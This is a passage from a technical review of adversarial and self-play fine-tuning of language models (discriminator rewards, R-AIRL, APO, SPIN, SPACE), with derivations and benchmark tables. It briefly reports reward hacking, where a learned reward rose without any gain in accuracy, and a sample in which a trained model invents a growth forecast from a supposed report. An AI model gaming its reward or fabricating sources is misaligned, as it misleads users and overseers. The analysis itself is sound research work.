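| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 87.8 | 89.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 50.6 | 43.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama 3.1 8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 53.5 | 55.1 |
| MedReason | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 66.3 | 66.5 |
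| MedReason | Llama 3.1 8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 76.3 | 75.1 |
| MedReason | Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.2 |

The sparse reward beats SFT in seven of the nine rows. Its lead on GSM8K is about 14 to 16 points. The other four wins are under 2 points, which is within the margins of error. The comparison has no row for the models before training, so part of the GSM8K lead may reflect damage from SFT, which trained the models to imitate human solutions very unlike their own.

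Dense rewards do worst in four of the nine rows, and do very badly for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K. Fanconi and colleagues attribute this to the judge's errors on single tokens, which make the reward noisier. The labels probably contribute too. A solution that goes wrong near the end is labelled negative throughout, so a dense judge learns to penalise the correct steps before the mistake.

It is unclear from the two versions whether the new labels helped. With dense rewards, Llama 3.1 8B reached 49% on GSM8K in the first version and 65% in the current one, but Qwen2.5-7B fell from 71% to 38%. Other settings also changed between the versions, including how the method averages rewards.

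For reranking, the model samples 16 solutions and the judge picks the one with the highest average reward. This beat a random pick from the same 16 in 26 of 27 settings, usually by a few points. The largest gain, 17.4 points, came from the dense judge whose language model had done so badly in training, and it raised that model to 55.7%, still well below SFT. A judge can therefore be useful for ranking solutions but poor to train against, because ranking needs only a rough ordering of a fixed set, while training pushes the model toward solutions that the judge overrates.

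The judges also worked on data they had not trained on. When they ranked GSM8K solutions from a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, judges trained on clinical questions gained as much as judges trained on arithmetic, 12 or 13 points depending on the judge's base model. This suggests that judges can be reused across domains, but also that they detect something general, perhaps incoherent reasoning, more than errors in arithmetic.

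The researchers tested whether the rewards identify the faulty step by changing one number or operator in a correct solution and looking for the sharpest drop in reward. With the best dense judge, that drop was within one token of the change in 66% of cases, compared with about 12% by chance. The first version used the same kinds of corruption in training, so natural mistakes may well be harder to find.

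### Which failures the experiments could detect

The three methods differ greatly in how easily their judges can cause problems, and their tests cover different subsets of the listed text GAN failures. In the table, "untested" means not tested in the main experiments.

| | Cheng and colleagues | Sun and van der Schaar | Fanconi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge updates | One new judge per round | Trained once | 250 steps alone, then alternating with the generator |
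| Generator training against the judge | Three rounds with rejection sampling, one with RRHF or DPO | None | Continuous, with GRPO |
| Discriminator dominance | Untested | Cannot stop learning, as nothing trains on the scores | Judge's accuracy tracked |
| High-variance rewards | Untested | Untested | Noisier rewards reported for dense judges, but no spread across seeds |
| Cycling | Untested | Impossible with one judge | Untested |
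| Reward hacking | Other reward models, GPT-4, people | Other reward models, GPT-4 | Correct answers; reported |
| Mode collapse | Untested | Untested | Named as a risk, with little measurement |

R-AIRL provides the best evidence on reward hacking because it checks whether answers are correct, which is a harder test than scoring them with a second reward model. In some runs the learned reward rose while accuracy on test questions did not. In others the discriminator's accuracy fell towards 50%, which supposedly indicates success in a GAN, but the language model had not improved. Fanconi and colleagues call this decoupling and saw it more with denser rewards. Accuracy near 50% could mean that the model's answers have become too similar to the reference answers to separate, or that the discriminator has stopped working, and accuracy alone can't show which. APO's outside scoring models are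 a weaker check because both learned from the same HH comparisons as the APO reward model, so they may miss the same errors.

Fanconi and colleagues list "adversarial mode collapse" among the limitations of dense rewards. The closest they come to measuring variety is in the first version of their paper, which counted a question as solved if any of ten solutions was right. On that count, Qwen2.5-7B tied with SFT at 95%, and Llama 3.1 8B trailed SFT by 3 points, compared with 6 points when each had a single solution. A generator that had collapsed onto one way of solving each problem would gain little from ten attempts, so these runs probably kept some variety. Neither APO nor the selection scheme has even an indirect measurement of this kind, although both favour the top-scoring answers over the rest.

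## Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN)

APO and R-AIRL each train a second model as the judge, and in both the judge was hard to keep reliable. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduces self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which needs no second model because the language model is its own judge. It learns to tell reference answers from answers generated by its previous version, and the same training turns it into the next generator. SPIN needs only the prompts and reference answers of an ordinary SFT dataset.

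### From two players to one loss

Each round begins with the current model, $p_{\theta_t}$, writing an answer $y'$ to every prompt $x$. Chen and colleagues call this model the opponent. The dataset supplies a reference answer $y$ to the same prompt, drawn from $p_{\text{data}}$. A judge $f$ learns to score the reference answer higher by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f(x,y)-f(x,y')\big)\big],$$

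where the loss $\ell$ falls as the gap between the two scores grows. The simplest choice, $\ell(t)=-t$, gives the objective of a Wasserstein GAN. But this loss has no lower limit, and training could push the scores of the opponent's answers towards minus infinity. Chen and colleagues therefore chose the logistic loss, $\ell(t)=\log(1+e^{-t})$, which is the Bradley–Terry loss written another way and flattens out as the gap widens.

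The generator moves next. It should write answers that the judge scores highly without straying far from the old model, so it maximises the average of $f$ minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from $p_{\theta_t}$. This is the KL-penalised problem from the first section, and the best generator is proportional to $p_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)\exp(f(x,y)/\lambda)$. A GAN would now need many training steps to move the generator towards that distribution. SPIN avoids them by restricting the judge. Its score must have the form

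$$f(x,y)=\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)}$$

for some language model $p_\theta$. With this score, $\exp(f/\lambda)$ is just the ratio $p_\theta/p_{\theta_t}$, the old model cancels, and the best generator is $p_\theta$. Training the judge has therefore already produced the generator that does best against it. Putting the restricted score into the judge's loss gives the whole method in one line:

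$$L_{\text{SPIN}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y'\mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y'\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The expectation is over prompts, reference answers $y$ from $p_{\text{data}}$ and generated answers $y'$ from $p_{\theta_t}$. The trained $p_\theta$ becomes the opponent in the next round.

For example, suppose $\lambda=0.1$ and training raises the log-probability of a reference answer from −190 to −180 and lowers that of the old model's answer from −100 to −105. The scores are then 1 and −0.5, the gap is 1.5, and the loss on this pair falls from 0.69 to 0.20.

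In principle, the restriction on the judge does not reduce its generality. *Direct Preference Optimization* proves that any reward can be written as such a log-ratio, up to a constant for each prompt that affects neither the comparisons nor the best policy. But the proof allows any distribution over answers, and a network of a given size can represent only some of them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the network may not be able to represent the ideal generator.

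Like DPO, SPIN trains on fixed pairs of texts without REINFORCE, so it avoids SeqGAN's noisy rewards, but its training signal can still vanish. The logistic loss weights each pair's gradient by $\sigma(-\text{gap})$, which is 0.5 at the start of a round and 0.007 once the gap reaches 5. With $\lambda=0.1$ and answers of 200 tokens, the gap reaches 5 when the average log-probability per token has risen by 0.125 on the reference answer and fallen by 0.125 on the generated one. The pair then adds almost nothing to the gradient, even if most of the shift was in tone or formatting.

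### The same loss as DPO on different data

With the logistic loss, SPIN's formula is the DPO loss with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024) treats each SPIN iteration as DPO with the previous version of the model as the reference policy. Chen and colleagues call the two methods "fundamentally different" because SPIN is iterative by design and also works with other convex, decreasing losses. But their experiments used the logistic loss, so in practice the methods differ in their data and in SPIN's changing reference policy.

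| | DPO | SPIN |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to make likelier | The one that an annotator preferred | The reference answer |
| Answer to make less likely | The one that the annotator rejected | The previous version's answer |
| Model in the denominators | Usually the SFT model, fixed throughout | The previous version, replaced every round |
| Target of training | Answers that annotators prefer | The distribution of the reference answers |

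In DPO's standard recipe, a person chooses between two answers from the same model, so the author's habits can't reveal which answer won. SPIN always labels the reference answer as better and the model's answer as worse. The judge can therefore tell them apart by their authors' habits, the same shortcut that made APO's pure discriminator so poor at predicting human preferences. SPIN's label is also wrong whenever the model's answer is better than the reference. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* that such mislabeled pairs can lead the judge to overfit and make training unstable.

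SPIN is also closer to SFT than its description as a game suggests. At the first update of a round, $p_\theta$ equals $p_{\theta_t}$, every gap is zero and every pair has weight one half. The gradient of the loss is then

$$-\frac{\lambda}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim p_{\theta_t}}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y'\mid x)\big]\Big).$$

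The second expectation is zero because a model's probabilities sum to 1, so their changes cancel. This leaves the SFT gradient multiplied by $\lambda/2$. On average, the first update in each round of SPIN therefore points in the same direction as an SFT update. The two methods differ only in later updates, when the old answers are no longer typical of the new model and lowering their probability starts to affect the average gradient.

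### What the two theorems guarantee

Theorem 5.2 in the SPIN paper says where training can come to rest. It assumes that $\ell$ is convex and never increases, that its slope at zero is negative, and that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces $p_{\text{data}}$ exactly. Under these assumptions:

- If the opponent already matches $p_{\text{data}}$, its parameters are a global minimum of the loss for any $\lambda\ge 0$.
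- If the opponent does not match $p_{\text{data}}$, there is a value of $\lambda$ for which its parameters are not a global minimum, so training has a reason to change them.

The first part follows from symmetry. When both kinds of answer have the same distribution, the judge's gap is as likely to be $t$ as $-t$. Because $\ell$ is convex, the average of $\ell(t)$ and $\ell(-t)$ is at least $\ell(0)$, which is the loss when the model is left unchanged. For the second part, Chen and colleagues set $p_\theta=p_{\text{data}}$ and increase $\lambda$ from zero. The loss starts at $\ell(0)$ with a negative slope, equal to $\ell'(0)$ times the sum of the two KL divergences between the data and the opponent. So for small enough $\lambda$, matching the data gives a lower loss than leaving the model unchanged.

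Chen and colleagues conclude that SPIN's training stops only when the model matches the data, but their theorem doesn't show that each round brings the model closer to that point.

Theorem 5.4 says what a single round does. It assumes the logistic loss, a global minimum of that loss, and a model that can represent the resulting distribution:

$$p_{\theta_{t+1}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

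The proof uses the same ideal score as APO, $\log(p_{\text{data}}/p_{\theta_t})$ plus a constant for each prompt. SPIN's score is $\lambda\log(p_{\theta_{t+1}}/p_{\theta_t})$. Setting the two equal and solving for the new model gives the formula.

The proof also shows that the lowest loss any judge could reach in a round is $\log 2\approx 0.69$ minus a Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how well an ideal judge could identify the reference answer in a pair. A loss of 0.69 on prompts outside the training set would therefore be as ambiguous as 50% accuracy was for R-AIRL's judge.

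### How $\lambda$ sets the size of each step

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B. The reference author gives A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and the model starts at 0.5 for each. Applying the formula in Theorem 5.4 repeatedly gives these probabilities for A:

| Rounds completed | $\lambda=2$ | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=0.5$ | $\lambda=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
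| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.941 | 0.999999 |
| 2 | 0.739 | 0.800 | 0.500 | almost 0 |
| 3 | 0.771 | 0.800 | 0.941 | almost 1 |
| 4 | 0.786 | 0.800 | 0.500 | almost 0 |

With $\lambda=1$, the model reaches the target in one round and stays there. With $\lambda=2$, it approaches gradually from one side. With $\lambda=0.5$, it overshoots to 0.941, returns to 0.5, and repeats this forever. With $\lambda=0.1$, each overshoot is larger than the last.

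The general rule follows from the log-odds. Let $d_t$ be the log-odds of A against B under the reference distribution minus the same log-odds under the model. When we divide the theorem's formula for A by its formula for B, the normalising constant cancels, and taking logarithms gives

$$d_{t+1}=\Big(1-\frac{1}{\lambda}\Big)\,d_t.$$

The same holds for any two answers to the same prompt, regardless of how many other answers there are. The error shrinks only if $1-1/\lambda$ lies between −1 and 1, which requires $\lambda>0.5$. When $\lambda$ is between 0.5 and 1, the model still converges, but it alternates between overshooting and undershooting. Chen and colleagues don't state the 0.5 threshold, but it follows directly from their theorem. Li and colleagues prove a related result, that for $\lambda\ge 1$ each exact round multiplies the KL divergence of the model from the data by at most $1-1/\lambda$.

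The SPIN experiments used values of the coefficient on both sides of the threshold. According to the paper's appendix, where the coefficient is written $\beta$, it was 0.1 in every iteration except the last, which used 5.0. Solving each round exactly would multiply the log-odds error by −9 per round at 0.1 and by 0.8 at 5.0. But the scores rose steadily at 0.1, so the training cannot have come close to exact solutions.

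SPIN used a peak learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, later lowered to $10^{-7}$. With batches of 64 and two passes over 50,000 pairs, the first iteration had about 1,560 updates. The loss has no exact minimum on a finite dataset, because a large enough model could memorise which answers are references and widen the gap between them and the generated answers indefinitely. The learning rate and the number of updates therefore limit how far the model moves in a round, and no theorem in the paper covers either.

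SPIN's stability therefore depends on tuning. A model that trained longer or faster at $\lambda=0.1$ could overshoot, and if this happened every round, its behaviour would swing back and forth, much as GANs cycle. One could check for overshooting by comparing how often the model and the reference author each show particular habits, such as refusing or giving a list. Chen and colleagues report benchmark scores, which can rise even when the model has gone past its target. They recommend a larger $\lambda$ for stability as the model nears the data, which fits the calculation. Later papers, including *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026), report that SPIN's optimisation is unstable over iterations. *SPACE* (2025) replaces the loss with one meant to converge stably.

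### The experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model

Chen and colleagues started from zephyr-7b-sft-full, a version of the open model Mistral-7B already trained with SFT on the 200,000 dialogues of UltraChat200k. They sampled 50,000 prompts from the same dialogues, using only the first exchange of each, and ran four iterations, numbered 0 to 3. From iteration 1 onwards, they added the previous iteration's pairs to the new ones, for a total of 100,000 pairs. The run took about 36 hours on eight A100 GPUs, with far more time spent on training than on generating answers.

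The main test was the Hugging Face Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages scores on six benchmarks. ARC contains school science questions, TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, Winogrande and HellaSwag test common sense, MMLU tests knowledge of many subjects, and GSM8K is the arithmetic set described earlier. A second test, MT-Bench, uses a strong language model to grade open-ended answers out of 10.

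| Model | Leaderboard average | MT-Bench | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | ARC | HellaSwag | Winogrande | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.14 | 5.94 | 26.76 | 43.73 | 60.41 | 82.85 | 74.19 | 60.92 |
| SPIN iteration 0 | 60.80 | 6.46 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 63.40 | 84.38 | 72.69 | 60.03 |
| SPIN iteration 1 | 62.12 | 6.65 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 65.19 | 84.96 | 72.30 | 59.34 |
| SPIN iteration 2 | 62.97 | 6.78 | 38.06 | 54.91 | 65.96 | 85.41 | 73.56 | 59.93 |
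| SPIN iteration 3 | 63.16 | not given | 38.97 | 54.90 | 65.87 | 85.54 | 73.72 | 59.99 |
| DPO from the starting model | 61.31 | not given | 33.43 | 55.19 | 63.65 | 84.44 | 72.61 | 58.52 |
| SPIN iteration 3, then DPO | 64.05 | not given | 37.98 | 60.07 | 66.47 | 86.17 | 78.06 | 59.68 |

SPIN raised the average score by 5 points without any new reference answers, while another epoch of SFT on UltraChat200k lowered it from 58.14 to 57.23. The first updates of SPIN and SFT point in the same direction on average, so the difference must come from later updates, where the negative examples matter, or from settings such as the learning rate.

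More than three-quarters of the gain came from GSM8K and TruthfulQA, while MMLU and Winogrande fell slightly. UltraChat is a collection of general conversations, so it probably taught the model little new arithmetic. More likely, SPIN made the model better at using what it already knew, or at laying out its working. The leaderboard is also a limited test of a generator, because all its benchmarks except GSM8K compare the probabilities the model gives to ready-made options instead of evaluating text it writes. The MT-Bench result is therefore more relevant, although another model graded the answers.

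The exact size of the GSM8K gain is uncertain. The model card for the iteration 2 checkpoint of *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* lists a GSM8K score of 32.75, compared with 38.06 in the paper, though its overall average of 63.54 is slightly higher than the paper's. In the notes to their code, Chen and colleagues warn that different versions of the evaluation software give different scores but say that the trend stays the same. The paper's comparisons all use one version, so they are probably sound. However, the paper reports no spread across random seeds, and the last gain of 0.19 points could easily be noise.

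The gains shrank from 2.66 points to 1.32, 0.85 and 0.19, which Chen and colleagues interpret as the model reaching a limiting point. But they also cut the learning rate to a fifth from iteration 2 onwards and raised $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 5.0 for iteration 3. This increase in $\lambda$ reduces the weight of a pair whose log-ratios differ by 1 from 0.475 to 0.007. The last iteration could hardly have changed the model much, even if the model had more to learn.

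### Whether the new rounds and the negatives help

APO's experiments left open whether replacing the judge after each round helps. SPIN provides somewhat better evidence. Chen and colleagues trained for more epochs on iteration 0's pairs and found that most of the improvement came in the first two. Further epochs did no harm, but the model never reached the scores of iteration 1, so old negatives seem to be of limited use. However, iteration 1 also used twice as many pairs and took log-ratios against a newer model, which allowed the trained model to move further from the starting point. The comparison supports running another round but doesn't show which of these changes made the difference.

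The added pairs from the previous iteration are a short form of replay, the usual remedy for cycling. Chen and colleagues don't test SPIN without these pairs, so we don't know how much they contributed to the steady rise. Adding them also takes the method slightly outside its theory, since both theorems assume that every negative comes from the current opponent. The same assumption matters to anyone who reuses the published data. According to the notes to the code, the starting checkpoint later changed, and users of the newer one should generate their own answers.

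Chen and colleagues also compared SPIN with DPO trained on about 62,000 preference pairs that GPT-4 had evaluated. DPO was half a point ahead after one round each, and SPIN overtook it after a second round. Whether that makes SPIN the better choice depends on whether preference labels or compute is scarcer. SPIN used no preference labels, but it had more rounds and more training, and DPO didn't get a second round with fresh answers. Perhaps more useful in practice is the last row of the table, which shows that running DPO after SPIN added another 0.89 points, with a gain of 5 on TruthfulQA. The preference labels therefore still contained information that the reference answers lacked.

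Li and colleagues later reran SPIN with the official code and recommended settings on 50,000 UltraChat examples, using three newer or differently trained models and five random seeds. Averaging their scores on ARC, MMLU, HellaSwag and Winogrande gives the following:

| Model | Before training | SFT | SPIN, three iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63.24 | 64.88 | 64.78 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.16 | 64.30 | 64.47 |
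| Qwen3-14B | 72.91 | 73.29 | 73.35 |

On these benchmarks, three iterations of SPIN did about as well as plain SFT on the same answers. SPIN did better on GSM8K, by 0.6 points for Qwen3-4B and 2.2 for Mistral-7B. These results are less favourable to SPIN than the original ones, but Chen and colleagues applied SPIN to a model already trained with SFT on the same data, while Li and colleagues compared the two methods as alternatives. Li and colleagues also left out TruthfulQA, where SPIN had gained 11 points, and had little reason to tune SPIN because they were proposing a rival method. Even so, their results suggest that SPIN's advantage over SFT is small or depends on the starting model and the benchmark.

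### ChatGPT's answers as the reference text

SPIN's reference answers in this experiment came from ChatGPT, a stronger model, so SPIN was in effect a way of distilling ChatGPT into a 7-billion-parameter model. The SPIN paper's experimental section says that OpenAI's Turbo models produced the UltraChat dialogues. *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* (2023), which introduced UltraChat, explains that one ChatGPT model played the user and another wrote the replies. Yet the SPIN paper describes the reference answers as human-annotated, and its conclusion says that the model improves without "feedback from stronger LLMs".

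One of the paper's sample answers shows that this kind of matching can teach a model ChatGPT's opening phrase without the caution behind it. The prompt asks how the economic growth of Horsham, an English town, compares with that of its neighbours. ChatGPT's reference answer says that it has no access to the latest data and suggests where to look. The starting model's answer has no such disclaimer. After iteration 0, the model opens with one, but by iteration 2 it follows the disclaimer with a growth forecast of 2.3% a year from a supposed consultancy report. In the other sample, the starting model wrongly says that two addresses in Bonn are the same place, and from iteration 1 onwards the model correctly says that they are different. Two examples can't show which kind of change is more common.

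A small $\lambda$ could make such habits much more frequent than they are in the reference text. Suppose ChatGPT opens with a disclaimer in 20% of its answers and the old model in 10%. An exact round at $\lambda=0.1$ would raise the new model's share to 99.7%. Real training stops far short of that, but it also raises the share, and nothing makes it stop at 20%. Useful differences can overshoot too, which may partly explain why SPIN improved a model that further SFT made worse. Sun and van der Schaar's classifier amplifies the effects of SFT in a similar way.

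When correctness can be checked, matching the reference author has another drawback, which is that SPIN penalizes correct answers written differently from the reference. *FormulaSPIN* (Xie, 2026) applied SPIN's loss to writing spreadsheet formulas, with the same coefficients of 0.1 and then 5.0. Summing five cells with a SUM function or with plus signs gives the same result, but if the model writes one and the reference uses the other, plain SPIN lowers the probability of the model's version. Xie reports that this makes the updates contradict each other, since the version used as the reference in one example can be the negative in another. With enough data, the contradictions should average out so that the model uses each version as often as the reference author does, but SPIN would still treat a correct formula in an unusual form like a wrong one. Xie therefore ran each formula and gave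 much less weight to negatives that produced the right result. With that change, exact matches to the reference rose by 6.7 points over SFT, and the gains became small after iteration 3.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of reference answers limits how much SPIN can improve a model. If training converges, the model behaves like the reference author, mistakes included. The loss does not reward answers for being better than the reference. Overshooting can take the model past the author on some trait for a round, as in the two-answer example, where A rose to 0.941. If A is the correct answer, this is an improvement, but the next exact round would undo it as if it were an error. Chen and colleagues suggest overcoming the limit with a target distribution that changes during training, which would require a source of better answers than the original dataset.

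## Why SPIN degrades over rounds, and the proposed repairs

In the original experiment, SPIN's average score rose in each of the four rounds, but by less each time. Four later reruns lasted five rounds, and in three of them the average peaked at iteration 2 and then fell. If each round brought the model closer to the reference author, extra rounds might not help, but they shouldn't hurt. The researchers who did the reruns attribute the decline to the loss, which they say becomes uninformative once the model's answers resemble the reference answers. That explanation holds only in a special case, so the repairs based on it may work for other reasons.

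### The peak at iteration 2

*SPACE* and *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, both by researchers at Nanjing University and Alibaba, each propose a new method and use SPIN as a baseline. Each paper has one run from zephyr-7b-sft-full, the model Chen and colleagues used, and one from plain Mistral-7B, without SFT. The reference text is again 50,000 UltraChat answers, which both papers describe as annotated by people or experts, although ChatGPT wrote them.

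In *SPACE*, the Zephyr model's average over ten benchmarks rose from 44.88 to 48.25 at iteration 2, then fell to 47.26 at iteration 4. The table shows the average recalculated over the six benchmarks of the original leaderboard, so that the two runs can be compared. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* leaves out two of those six, so the table includes only its GSM8K score.

| Iteration | Six benchmarks, original run | Six benchmarks, *SPACE* rerun | GSM8K, original run | GSM8K, *SPACE* rerun | GSM8K, *Triplets* rerun |
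|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 58.14 | 57.39 | 26.76 | 25.85 | 25.85 |
| 0 | 60.80 | 59.24 | 35.10 | 29.34 | 30.06 |
| 1 | 62.12 | 60.46 | 35.78 | 31.08 | 32.47 |
| 2 | 62.97 | 61.18 | 38.06 | 36.62 | 36.62 |
| 3 | 63.16 | 60.58 | 38.97 | 33.59 | 33.32 |
| 4 | not run | 60.21 | not run | 31.69 | 35.54 |

The two averages rise similarly up to iteration 2 and diverge at iteration 3. In the original run, Chen and colleagues had already cut the learning rate, and for iteration 3 they raised $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 5.0. The settings listed for the reruns include neither SPIN's $\lambda$ nor its learning rate, so the reruns may not have made these late changes, which restrain the model's updates. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* used only 50,000 newly generated answers in each round, so its reruns also seem to have dropped the previous round's pairs, which the original run kept. The decline may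 therefore show how SPIN behaves without its developers' schedule.

Between iterations 2 and 4, the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K accounts for 85% of the points lost in the six-benchmark rerun, and the average of the other five drops by less than 0.2 points. GSM8K has over 1,000 test problems, so the standard error of a score is about 1.5 points or less, and the choice of questions is unlikely to explain its 5-point loss.

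Differences between training runs are a bigger worry, because neither paper repeats its runs with different random seeds. With Mistral-7B, SPIN's GSM8K score at iteration 1 is 32.85 in one paper and 39.67 in the other. On IFEval, which uses a program to check whether answers follow instructions such as a minimum length, the Zephyr model scored 14.46 at iteration 2 in both papers, but at iteration 4 it scored 11.75 in *SPACE* and 22.88 in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*. Its iteration 2 scores match to the second decimal on all eight benchmarks the papers share, so both probably report the same checkpoint, and the shared peak is not independent confirmation.

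The Mistral runs are even less regular. In *SPACE*, the average went from 48.42 to 48.51, then 47.82, 49.33, 48.61 and 48.57. In the other paper, it fell from 42.60 at iteration 0 to 41.30 at iteration 3, then recovered to 42.32. SPIN seems to stop improving after about three rounds in these settings and sometimes to lose several points on arithmetic, but we can't conclude that it reliably collapses.

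### Whether the loss becomes constant

Both papers give the same explanation. If the generated answer $y'$ is identical to the reference answer $y$, the two log-ratios in SPIN's loss cancel and the loss is $\log 2$ whatever the model does. Every setting of the parameters is then equally good, which the researchers say makes training unstable. (*SPACE* prints SPIN's loss as one loss minus another. The SPIN paper applies a single loss to the difference between the two scores, and the analysis here uses that form.)

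The cancellation does happen when the model's answer is identical to the reference, and this sometimes occurs. In one sample from *SPACE*, the model trained with the new method answers a short question about a news story with exactly the reference sentence at iteration 2. But long answers would almost never match, even if the model had learned the reference distribution perfectly, because two separate draws from the same distribution usually differ.

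So suppose that the distributions match but the individual answers don't. By SPIN's Theorem 5.2, the current model then minimises the loss, and with the logistic loss no other model does equally well. To see why, write $g(y)=\log\big(p_\theta(y\mid x)/p_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)\big)$ for the change that training makes to an answer's log-probability. The difference $g(y)-g(y')$ averages zero, so Jensen's inequality for convex functions gives

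$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(\lambda g(y)-\lambda g(y')\big)\big]\;\ge\;\ell(0)=\log 2.$$

Because the logistic loss is strictly convex, the two sides are equal only if $g$ has the same value for every answer. Probabilities sum to 1, so that value must be zero, and the new model must equal the old one. The objection would be right for the linear loss $\ell(t)=-t$, which Chen and colleagues rejected for a different reason.

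However, the optimum can be very shallow. Suppose the model and the reference author both choose equally between two answers. If training shifts the model's probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, the expected loss rises by 0.0102 at $\lambda=1$ but by only 0.0001 at $\lambda=0.1$. For small shifts the penalty grows with $\lambda^2$, so at SPIN's usual coefficient the loss does little to stop a good model from drifting.

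Even where the loss is constant, the explanation would account for a plateau but not a decline. A constant loss has no gradient, so an identical pair leaves the model unchanged. It is also unclear whether the gap had closed. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* shows that at iteration 1 SPIN still gave reference answers higher rewards (log-ratios) than generated ones. The paper's curves stop at iteration 2, before the scores fell.

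This would also be the opposite of discriminator dominance in text GANs. In SPIN, the training signal fades when the judge can no longer separate the two kinds of text, which is the intended endpoint of GAN training.

### What can still move a good model

When the model's distribution matches the data's, the gradient is zero on average but not for each pair. At the start of a round, each pair raises the log-probability of one answer and lowers that of another with equal weight. These updates would cancel over unlimited data, but they don't fully cancel over 50,000 prompts. Training also uses RMSProp, an optimiser that divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so the steps don't become small when the gradient is weak. Text GANs also had noisy updates, but their noise came from estimating a reward with a few samples.

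Having only one reference answer per prompt makes this worse. A single answer doesn't show which of its features are typical of the author and which are accidental, and the model can lower its loss by memorising the accidental ones. A text GAN's discriminator can memorise its training set in the same way. Five rounds of two epochs train the model on every reference answer ten times. But the two repaired methods repeat the answers just as often and keep improving, so repetition can't be the whole cause.

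A third problem, which SPIN shares with DPO, is that the loss can fall while both answers become less likely. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of a reference answer by 5 and that of the generated answer by 20. At $\lambda=0.1$ the gap is 1.5 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.20, the same as if the reference answer had gained 10 and the generated one had lost 5. The lost probability goes to answers in neither set, which are not part of the loss. Curves in *SPACE* show that under SPIN both kinds of answer lose probability at iteration 0, and the generated ones lose it faster. Text GANs had no direct counterpart to this problem, because the reference text never entered the generator's loss.

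Overshooting could produce the same symptom. In the earlier example with two answers, the reference author gives B 20% of the time, and one exact round at $\lambda=0.1$ makes B almost impossible. The average log-probability of the author's answers then drops from −0.69 to −2.8, even though the loss is at its minimum. If overshooting caused the decline in the reruns, it would be related to the cycling of GANs. The published curves don't distinguish the two causes.

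### SPACE: judging each answer separately

The method SPACE drops the comparison within a pair. It gives each answer $u$ the score $r(u)=\log\big(p_\theta(u\mid x)/p_{\theta_t}(u\mid x)\big)$ and classifies it as reference or generated. With one generated answer for each reference answer, the loss is

$$L_{\text{SPACE}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(r(y))\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(-r(y'))\big].$$

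This comes from noise contrastive estimation, a 2010 technique that learns a distribution by training a classifier to tell data from noise. Here the noise is the previous model's output. The loss is also the same as the original GAN discriminator's, with $D=\sigma(r)$, so the ideal score is $\log(p_{\text{data}}/p_{\theta_t})$. One exact round would therefore take the model to $p_{\text{data}}$, as would one exact round of SPIN at $\lambda=1$.

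At the first update of a round, SPACE's gradient on a pair equals SPIN's apart from the factor $\lambda$. The methods differ when both answers become less likely. In the example where the reference answer's log-probability falls by 5 and the generated answer's by 20, SPIN's loss improves, but SPACE's rises from 1.39 to 5.01. A pair of identical answers has no effect in SPIN, whereas SPACE's loss on it is lowest when the answer's probability stays the same. SPACE's gradient on a pair also nears zero sooner, once each log-probability has changed by 5 in the right direction, compared with 25 for SPIN at $\lambda=0.1$.

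The training curves partly support this. Reference answers became more likely during iteration 0, but in the next two rounds their scores stayed near zero while those of generated answers kept falling. The later rounds therefore mostly made the model's own previous answers less likely.

The table gives averages over the ten benchmarks. S-IPO, another baseline, is a self-play version of a preference method that uses a squared loss to push the gap towards a fixed size.

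| Model and method | Start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, SPIN | 48.42 | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
| Mistral-7B, S-IPO | 48.42 | 48.54 | 48.13 | 48.24 | 48.45 | 48.42 |
| Mistral-7B, SPACE | 48.42 | 50.18 | 51.48 | 51.83 | 52.03 | 52.43 |
| Zephyr-7B, SPIN | 44.88 | 46.69 | 47.53 | 48.25 | 47.78 | 47.26 |
| Zephyr-7B, S-IPO | 44.88 | 46.22 | 46.70 | 44.62 | 45.03 | 44.76 |
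| Zephyr-7B, SPACE | 44.88 | 47.42 | 48.06 | 48.46 | 48.69 | 49.00 |

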